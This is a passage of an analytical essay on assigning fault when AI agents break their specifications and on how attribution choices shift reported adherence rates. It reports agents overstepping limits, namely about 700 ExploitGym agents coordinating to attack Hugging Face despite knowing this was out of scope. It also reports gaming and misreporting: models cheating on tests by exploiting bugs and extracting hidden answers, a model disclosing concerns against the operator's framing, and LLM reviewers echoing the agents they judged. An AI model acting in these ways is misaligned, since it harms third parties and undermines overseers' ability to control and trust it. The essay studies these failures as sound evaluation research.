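Even with a single model and a single environment, an edit may remove one cause and leave others. Aditya and Gerson, in the MATS research programme, call the study of why a model acted as it did *model forensics*. In one of their tests, Kimi K2.5 had to improve a company's email to investors. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main client used the product to monitor a population in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model added its concerns to the email. Aditya and Gerson count this as whistleblowing. Whether it violates a specification depends on the clauses in force. It would, for instance, if the operator had validly forbidden the model to disclose internal documents.

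| Change | Whistleblowing rate |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Ethical content removed | 35% |
| Several suspected causes removed together | About 3% |
| Legal review replaced with mundane content | 0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 used instead of Kimi K2.5 | 0% |

Stopping after removing the ethical content would have identified a strong cause but left more than half of the behaviour unexplained. Separately removing legal concerns, risks or the threat to investors lowered the rate by around 10 percentage points each. Only the combined edits brought it near zero. The results also resemble the refund example because replacing either the legal review or the model eliminates the behaviour.

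Aditya and Gerson argue that the causes don't simply add up. In their example, changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect by default, but lowered the rate from 18% to 13% once they had removed several other causes. The general point is right, but this example is weak evidence for it. It would take about 400 runs in each condition to distinguish a drop of that size clearly from noise.

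The recipient of the email made a larger difference. The model disclosed its concerns in 88% of runs when writing to the company's board, 29% to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. Aditya and Gerson conclude that the recipient's financial stake mattered. This would have been hard to learn from the model's explanations, which tended to list many motives. The ethical content had the largest effect, but it was not the reason the model cited most often.

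They also warn that it can be hard to know what an edit has changed. Deleting a passage about surveillance removes an ethical problem but may also make the company look like a safer investment. An investigator can reduce this ambiguity by testing several edits that remove the same suspected cause in different ways.

*Model Incrimination* uses a similar method in six environments, forming hypotheses from the model's written reasoning and testing them by editing the environment. Its premise is that a concerning action doesn't establish that a model is misaligned, because the action may come from confusion. It finds that Kimi K2 Thinking takes shortcuts because of a disposition toward less effort. It was harder to establish whether the model believed it was going against the user's wishes, and confounds limited the researchers' confidence in their answer.

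An agent that breaks a rule is at fault whether it misread the rule or ignored it. Knowing which happened helps the developer decide how alarmed to be and what to fix, since clearer wording would do little for a model that already understood the rule.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested agents on ExploitGym, an evaluation in which each agent must exploit a specified vulnerability in a target program. Agents that were supposed to be isolated began communicating on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what outside investigators learned in six days at OpenAI.

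The breach is fairly clear. The instructions limited each agent to the intended vulnerability, and METR found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and joined it anyway. Dividing responsibility among the models, the evaluation and OpenAI's choices is much harder.

OpenAI asked METR to add a seventh question, whether the nature of the evaluation contributed to the behaviour, and METR's answer was essentially yes. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited with the intended vulnerability, though they didn't intend this. An agent with an impossible task tends to search widely for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also launched tens of thousands of agents at once, some with budgets large enough for several days of work, which allowed the agents to organise ambitious joint projects.

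According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Unlike the ActBench share, that share is far above what the benchmark's make-up would produce. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed on the board as a solved one. This doesn't show that impossibility was the cause, because agents with unsolved tasks probably worked longer, and OpenAI found that longer work made an agent more likely to join the board. A direct test would replace the impossible tasks with solvable ones and change nothing else.

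Impossible tasks are a defect in the evaluation, but they didn't force a violation. An agent could have reported that it had found no solution, just as the model in the Model Spec's airline example has to admit that it couldn't get the fee waived. The messages on the board don't excuse the agents either, because nobody with authority over the agents had set up the board or approved what they did there. METR notes that agents may have taken requests from other agents as instructions, and one researcher suggested that training to collaborate could explain this.

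OpenAI found that similar behaviour had earned rewards in training before the incident. In one training task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program obtained the original instead, copied it and received a positive reward. Both cheating and out-of-bounds probing of the environment became more common over training runs that contributed to the main model. These findings come from OpenAI's review of its own training, which was outside METR's remit. The model is still at fault, because fault here means that its behaviour fell short of its instructions, but the findings suggest that the repair has to include the training tasks and their rewards.

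OpenAI also chose to run the agents without the safeguards it uses in its products, because it wanted to measure their full abilities. In preliminary experiments after the incident, adding the production software and system prompt could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's report doesn't name the model used in those experiments, so the same reduction might not apply to the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had a chance to intervene on 27 June, when its staff linked suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

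Nobody outside OpenAI could test these explanations by re-running the main agents. An internal research model powered about 95% of the agents in the attack, and METR couldn't query it. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't use the model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. Investigators therefore couldn't restore an agent to the point just before it joined the attack and give it a solvable task, an empty message board or the production system prompt. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was available, but experiments on it would have measured Sol's tendencies rather than the internal model's. Shutting down a dangerous model was sensible, but a developer could keep a copy in a secure setting for this kind of test.

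METR therefore worked mainly from transcripts and messages. It had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and used Sol agents to do much of the reading. It found that these agents often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, Sol's account left out that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious and deceptive. A follow-up reviewer then suggested that the first account might have overstated the problem, partly because the agent had approval from others on the board. This is a serious weakness in a judge of fault, because an agent can believe it had permission when nobody entitled to give it had done so.

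The evidence supports assigning fault to both the models and OpenAI. The models exceeded explicit limits, and OpenAI had rewarded related behaviour in training, run the agents without its usual safeguards and failed to act on early warnings. It is still unclear how much the impossible tasks or any other single factor contributed.

### Deciding who was at fault

The following procedure puts the questions about duty before the experiments, so that we don't assign fault on the basis of a large measured effect alone.

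1. **Identify the violation.** Name the clause, the version of the specification and the breach step.
2. **Check for permission.** If someone entitled to waive the clause had done so, there was no violation. If two instructions conflicted, the model should have followed the one with more authority. If neither had more, whoever issued them is at fault.
3. **Check whether the agent could comply.** Asking, stopping and reporting failure all count as options. If none of them would have satisfied the clause, the fault lies with whoever set up the task or its environment.
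4. **Check what the agent could know.** If it reasonably relied on false information, the fault lies with whoever supplied it, whether that was the user, the operator or another party. If the same model had produced the information earlier, go back to that step.
5. **Look for other neglected duties.** The model is at fault if it had no permission, could comply and had enough information. The operator or user may be at fault as well, for example if the shop knew about the false note and left it in place.
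6. **Test the causes.** Resample the step, edit the suspected part of the environment and swap the model, alone and in combination. The results show which repairs would help, and they may overturn an earlier answer. If no model ever complies in the original environment, for instance, the investigator should look again at whether compliance was possible.
7. **Report what is missing.** If the answer depends on a lost record, an unavailable model or an ambiguous clause, the fault is undetermined.

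Shared fault can be described by stating what each side did wrong, without assigning percentages. "The model ignored the confirmation rule, and the shop left a false approval in its records" identifies what needs fixing on each side, whereas a 60–40 split would imply a measurement that nobody has made.

When a verdict is undetermined, investigators should name the evidence that would settle it. In the refund run, this might be the edit history of the notes field. Without that history, they can report that the note raised the violation rate and that another model usually did not follow it, but not whether a manager with the authority to waive confirmation wrote the note. Investigators should also keep undetermined cases separate from those where the environment was clearly at fault, because excluding cases where the environment was at fault changes the adherence rate.

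## How attribution choices change the reported adherence rate

Developers and auditors who have examined many runs usually summarise them with an *adherence rate*, the share of runs, steps or applicable cases in which the agent followed the specification. The rate depends on how often the agent broke a clause, but also on what they count, what they divide by and which runs they leave out. These choices can change the rate by tens of percentage points even when the agent's behaviour stays the same.

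### Six rates from the same 200 runs

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the shop records 200 runs of its support agent, 2,000 steps in all, and checks them against the rule that refunds need the customer's confirmation. The agent issued refunds in 80 runs and broke the rule in 40 of them. Some of those 40 runs contain several unconfirmed refunds, so the checker flagged 100 steps. An investigator then found the model at fault in 24 of the 40 runs, the environment in 8 and the user in 6, and left 2 undetermined.

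| What counts as a failure | Calculation | Rate | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every run with a violation | 160/200 | 80% | How often did a whole run follow the rule? |
| Only runs where the model was at fault | 176/200 | 88% | How often did a run end without a violation that was the model's fault? |
| Every run with a violation, after removing the 16 not attributed to the model | 160/184 | 87.0% | How often did the model comply, leaving aside violations not attributed to it? |
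| Every flagged step | 1,900/2,000 | 95% | What share of the agent's steps kept to the rule? |
| One originating step per violating run | 1,960/2,000 | 98% | How rarely did a step start a violation? |
| Every violation, among the 80 runs with a refund | 40/80 | 50% | When the agent gave a refund, how often did it follow the rule? |

The 80% adherence rate describes the deployment as customers experienced it, so it suits a shop deciding whether to keep the agent running. It understates the model's own adherence, because 14 of the violations were not the model's fault. The rate also depends on run length. If each step carried the same independent risk, an agent that complied in 80% of ten-step runs would comply in only 64% of twenty-step runs.

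The 88% rate counts only violations attributed to the model, so every other run that broke the rule counts as compliant. Broken tests can therefore raise the rate. If the shop added 100 runs in which a faulty environment caused every violation, the rate would rise to 276/300, or 92%. Poor records raise it too, since undetermined runs don't count against the model. If the shop lost the logs for half of the 24 runs where the model was at fault, the rate would be 94%.

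Dropping the 16 runs gives a rate of 87.0%, which no longer gives credit for violating runs. The difference from 88% is small because there are few such runs. This rate's weakness is that the investigator looks for reasons to drop a run only after it has gone wrong.

The step rates look much better mainly because most steps had no chance of breaking the rule. The 98% and 80% rates use the same 40 violations, but the 98% rate divides them by ten times as many units. An agent that made twice as many harmless look-ups would score 97.5% and 99% instead of 95% and 98%. The 95% rate also counts one bad plan five times if it leads to five refunds. The 98% rate counts it once. That rate also stays the same if a judge names the wrong originating step, because the run still counts as one violation. But it also counts two unrelated violations in the same run as one.

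The 50% figure is the most useful one for a shop that plans to send the agent more refund requests. Its 95% interval is about 39% to 61%, wider than the 74% to 85% interval for the 80% figure. The 50% figure also depends on when the rule is taken to apply. Here the rule applies only when the agent issues a refund, so runs in which the agent rightly withholds one don't count toward adherence. If a refund had been possible in 120 runs, counting all of those runs would give 67%.

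These choices can be combined. Among the 80 runs with a refund, counting only the model's faults gives an adherence rate of 70%, or 62.5% if the 16 runs with other faults are dropped. Measured over steps, the rate is 98.8% when only the 24 originating steps where the model was at fault count as violations. The same records therefore give correctly calculated rates ranging from 50% to 98.8%.

The example also assigns each violating run to only one category. If the model had shared the fault in five of the eight runs attributed to the environment, 29 runs would count against it and its adherence rate would fall from 88% to 85.5%. Anyone reporting the rate has to explain how they treat shared fault.

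### One formatting rule in 456 telecom runs

Real specifications contain many clauses, and a single one can determine the result. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, checked 20 rules against 456 published τ²-bench runs in which an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave telecom support. The counts for four of the rules show how much the adherence rate depends on the denominator.

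| Rule | Runs where it applied | Runs that broke it | Adherence where it applied | Adherence over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer before changing an account | 302 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Confirm that the SIM card works after reseating it | 218 | 118 | 46% | 74% |
| Do not restore a line after seeing that its contract has ended | 32 | 30 | 6% | 93% |
| Do not combine text and a tool call in one message | 456 | 452 | 1% | 1% |

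The agent broke the third rule by restoring the line in 30 of the 32 runs where the rule applied, but dividing by all 456 runs makes the violation rate look low. The benchmark's score would not have revealed these violations, because 22 of the 30 runs passed.

The last rule concerns only the format of messages. The airline agent in Sharma and colleagues' example broke a similar rule four times in one successful run. Huang reports the violation counts with and without the formatting rule, and several overall rates can be calculated from them.

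| Overall measure | With the formatting rule | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that broke no rule | At most 4 of 456 (0.9%) | 118 of 456 (25.9%) |
| Rules kept, counting only cases where they applied | 74.7% | 84.4% |
| Rules kept, counting every rule in every run | 89.1% | 93.8% |

A developer could defend leaving out the formatting rule, since breaking it probably harmed nobody. The report still needs to disclose the omission, because the rule was in the agent's instructions and the agent broke it almost every time. Weighting violations by severity avoids having to either count a violation fully or leave it out, but it requires more judgement. AgentPex, for example, distinguishes a forbidden sequence of actions that succeeded from one that the agent attempted and then corrected.

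Four rules account for 307 of the remaining 540 violations. To decide whether they applied, Huang's checker used the benchmark's record of which fault it had planted in the customer's phone. The agent couldn't see that record, but it might have been able to diagnose the fault, so it may still be responsible for some of these violations. The count doesn't show how often a diagnosis was possible. Without these four rules and the formatting rule, adherence in applicable cases is 92.0%.

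Safeguards around the model can also change the rate. Huang took the 30 recorded attempts to restore expired lines and replayed them through a gate, a program that checks each call before it runs. The gate rejected all of them. With the gate in place, the deployment would follow the rule against restoring expired lines every time, even if the model kept attempting it. A report should therefore specify whether blocked attempts count as violations.

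Finally, the 456 runs are not 456 independent tests. They come from 114 tasks, each attempted four times. No run broke the rule against making more than one tool call per message. If every run were independent, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate would be 0.66%. Treating the tasks as the independent units raises it to

$$1-0.05^{1/114}\approx 2.6\%.$$

The same problem is worse for step rates, because the steps in one run depend on one another.

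### Which runs leave the count

Whether to drop a run can matter more than how to score it. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallowed. In one task, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

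| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three results a robust measurement. The time horizon measures capability rather than adherence, but both raise the same counting problem. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, which made the interval so wide. Discarding them would be harder to defend for an adherence rate, because using a disallowed strategy is usually a violation in itself.

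Excluding runs for seemingly technical errors can change the reported rate even more. τ-bench, the benchmark family that includes τ²-bench, treats empty responses and malformed tool calls as infrastructure errors, so it retries the run up to three times and then drops it. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, attributes these errors to the model. Under the original rule, the small model Qwen3.5-4B scored 93.3% on the airline tasks, although 75 of its 150 runs had ended in empty responses. When such runs counted as failures, it scored 28.7%. Stronger models rarely make these errors, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score changed by only two points.

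A developer that tests its own model has an incentive to exclude too many violations, because each one it blames on the environment raises the model's adherence rate. It also has the opportunity, because it often builds the environment and decides which violations to investigate. Nobody has a similar reason to look for defects in the runs that went well.

In the 200-run example, suppose the false approval note that led to the eight violations attributed to the environment was also in the order records of 32 compliant runs. Dropping only the eight violating runs raises the adherence rate from 80% to 160/192, or 83.3%. Dropping all 40 runs with the note leaves 128 compliant runs out of 160, which is still 80%. The rate rises only when the exclusion is limited to failures. An investigator should therefore define a defect by the state of the environment, regardless of the run's outcome, and search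 every run for it.

Excluding a run can be fair and still remove important evidence. For example, an order record containing a false approval realistically tests whether the agent follows instructions that have no authority. If the developer discards such runs as broken, the adherence rate covers only the easier part of the agent's work.

The developer replies that counting broken environments against a model also misstates its conduct, and there is good evidence for this. Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of τ-bench's airline and retail tasks were invalid. Some were impossible, and others accepted only one of several reasonable actions. On six of the airline tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.8% before the researchers repaired them and 77.8% after. The repaired tasks were also translated into Japanese, but this is unlikely to explain the increase, since most models did worse in Japanese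 on tasks that needed no repair.

Yano and colleagues also compared J-tau with a cruder machine translation that lacked these repairs, and used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the cause of each failure. The results for GLM-5.2 on the retail tasks were as follows.

| | J-tau | Machine translation |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 279 | 256 |
| Failed because of the agent | 23 | 18 |
| Failed because of the simulated user | 36 | 14 |
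| Failed because of the evaluation | 4 | 54 |
| Share passed | 81.6% | 74.9% |
| Share without an agent failure | 93.3% | 94.7% |

The agent caused slightly fewer failures in the machine-translated version, even though its pass rate there was clearly lower. Most of that gap comes from the evaluation. This supports separating failures by cause, though a language model did the separating. The runs also measure task success, so they don't show how often the agent broke a clause.

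The best response to a broken environment is to repair it and repeat every affected run, including the compliant ones. If that isn't possible, the report should give the adherence rate both with and without the excluded runs.

Most tests simulate the user, so excluding the user's share of failures makes the rate depend on the choice of simulator. In *UserProxyBench* (2026), the same GPT-5.5 agent's average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 when only the simulated user changed. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, compared simulated users with human participants on τ²-bench. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite playing the user, the share of failures attributed to the user differed from the human figure by 6 percentage points under their own method and by 67 under another. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), agents caused a larger share of failures with simulated users than with people.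 A rate that excludes the user's share therefore applies only to the kind of user in the test.

Some reports already give the counts a reader needs to judge how attribution choices affect the adherence rate. Two annotators for *τ-Knowledge* (2026) read 194 runs and found 4 in which the simulated user's mistakes could have prevented a correct agent from succeeding. *UserProxyBench* reports that 7 of its 2,625 runs were unscored, 2 because of infrastructure errors and 5 because no scoring criterion applied.

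### When the attributor makes mistakes

So far we have assumed that the 24 attributions to the model are correct. In practice, whoever assigns fault will make mistakes, and language models that name a responsible step make many. An attributor's *sensitivity* for model fault is the share of the model's faults that it identifies. Its *specificity* is the share of other cases that it does not blame on the model.

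Suppose the attributor has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, and examines the 40 violating runs. Counting the two undetermined runs as not the model's fault, it will on average report

$$0.8\times 24+(1-0.9)\times 16=20.8$$

runs as the model's fault instead of 24. The adherence rate becomes 89.6% instead of 88%. The error is fairly small because the 4.8 missed cases are partly offset by 1.6 false ones.

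This attributor undercounts the model's faults when the model is at fault in more than a third of violating runs, and overcounts them when the share is lower. A better model at fault in 6 of 40 violating runs would appear to be at fault in 8.2, so its reported adherence rate would be 95.9% instead of 97%. The real gap of 9 points between the two models would shrink to 6.3.

The reported adherence rate also depends on which runs the attributor examines. If it read all 200 runs without a separate check for violations, and had the same specificity on compliant ones, it would wrongly blame the model in 17.6 runs. That would bring the total blamed on the model to 36.8 runs, for an adherence rate of 81.6%.

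There is a standard correction for such errors, the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language model judges. If the attributor examines $N$ runs and reports $A$ of them as the model's fault, the corrected number is

$$\hat{F}=\frac{A-N(1-\text{specificity})}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}=\frac{20.8-40\times 0.1}{0.7}=24.$$

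The numerator subtracts the false reports expected if the model were never at fault, and dividing by the denominator scales the remainder up to account for missed cases.

The investigator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a *validation sample*, a set of runs in which people have also decided who was at fault. Errors in those estimates make the corrected number less certain. If $\theta$ is the true share of model fault, $p$ the share the attributor reports, $q_1$ its sensitivity and $q_0$ its specificity, the variance is approximately

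$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{N}+\theta^2\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}+(1-\theta)^2\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of validation runs with and without model fault. With 50 of each, the 95% interval in the example runs from about 14 to 34 faults, or an adherence rate between 83% and 93% if the total of 40 violations stays fixed. It would make little sense to have people read 100 validation runs for this when they could read all 40 violating runs.

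Correction is more useful when there are thousands of violations, but only if the attributor is accurate. Suppose there are 4,000 violating runs and the investigator wants to estimate the model's share of fault to within 5 percentage points. By the formula above, this attributor would need about 510 validation runs, two thirds of them with model fault. People could get the same precision without the attributor by reading about 370 randomly chosen runs. An attributor with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95 would need only about 175 validation runs.

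The validation runs should come from the same deployment and cover the same clauses, and the reviewers should decide without seeing the attributor's answer. The runs need to include enough cases with and without a violation. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each and using the results to decide how to divide the rest. When violations are rare, most of the effort has to go into cases without one, because a false-alarm rate of only 1% would produce about 100 false reports in 10,000 runs with 20 real violations. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) therefore sizes its validation samples by the number of violation-free cases checked.

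Reusing one validation sample for two models can make the better one appear worse. For example, a new model might be at fault in 20 of its 40 violating runs, giving it a true adherence rate of 90%, compared with the old model's 88%. Because the new model states its plans more openly, the attributor's sensitivity rises to 0.95, but false attributions are also more common, with a specificity of 0.85. The attributor therefore reports 22 faults. Correcting that number with the old model's error rates gives 25.7 faults and an adherence rate of 87.1%, which is below the old model's rate.

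Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in real data. When two models were compared on biology questions using a shared validation sample, the result favoured the wrong model with high confidence. Fiedler recommends checking the quantity in the correction's denominator separately for each model. With one of the judges, it was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. These values are too low and too far apart for the shared correction to be trustworthy.

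No correction can recover violations if the checker reports none. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a deployed food-ordering agent that must get explicit confirmation before it places an order. An automatic gate passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. If such a gate raises no false alarms, the correction formula gives zero violations for any positive sensitivity and divides by zero when sensitivity is zero.

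The gate had a perfect record because it failed a conversation only when the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed check. It was not connected to the language model judge, which had noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations in a larger batch. The human review doesn't give a simple replacement rate either. Its 23 defects are not necessarily 23 faulty conversations, so they don't show that 77% of the conversations were clean.

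### What to report

A report should give counts as well as percentages, so readers can calculate the rate they need. The following items would cover the choices that changed the rates above.

| Item | What to state, with the 200-run example where it applies |
|---|---|
| Clauses | The version and wording of each clause, and any clause left out, with the reason |
| System | The model version, prompt, tools, gates and simulated user, and whether blocked attempts count |
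| Units | 200 runs and 2,000 steps, with the number of separate tasks behind them |
| Applicability | 80 runs with a refund, and why the rule applies only to those |
| Violations before attribution | 40 runs and 100 flagged steps, giving 80% of all runs and 50% of applicable runs |
| Fault | Model 24, environment 8, user 6, undetermined 2, with any shared cases listed |
| Undetermined runs | A range, here 87% to 88%, depending on whether both count against the model |
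| Exclusions | The number and reason, whether the rule was fixed in advance and applied to compliant runs, and the rate without exclusions |
| Attributor | Sensitivity and specificity for each model, the validation sample, and the raw and corrected counts |
| Uncertainty | An interval that allows for repeated tasks and for errors in the validation sample |
| Independence | Who ran the tests, who assigned fault and who could block publication |

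METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol is a good example of the last item. METR discloses that OpenAI had to review and approve the text, and that it understood the review to concern confidential information. METR didn't change its conclusions as a result of the review, but it warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information.
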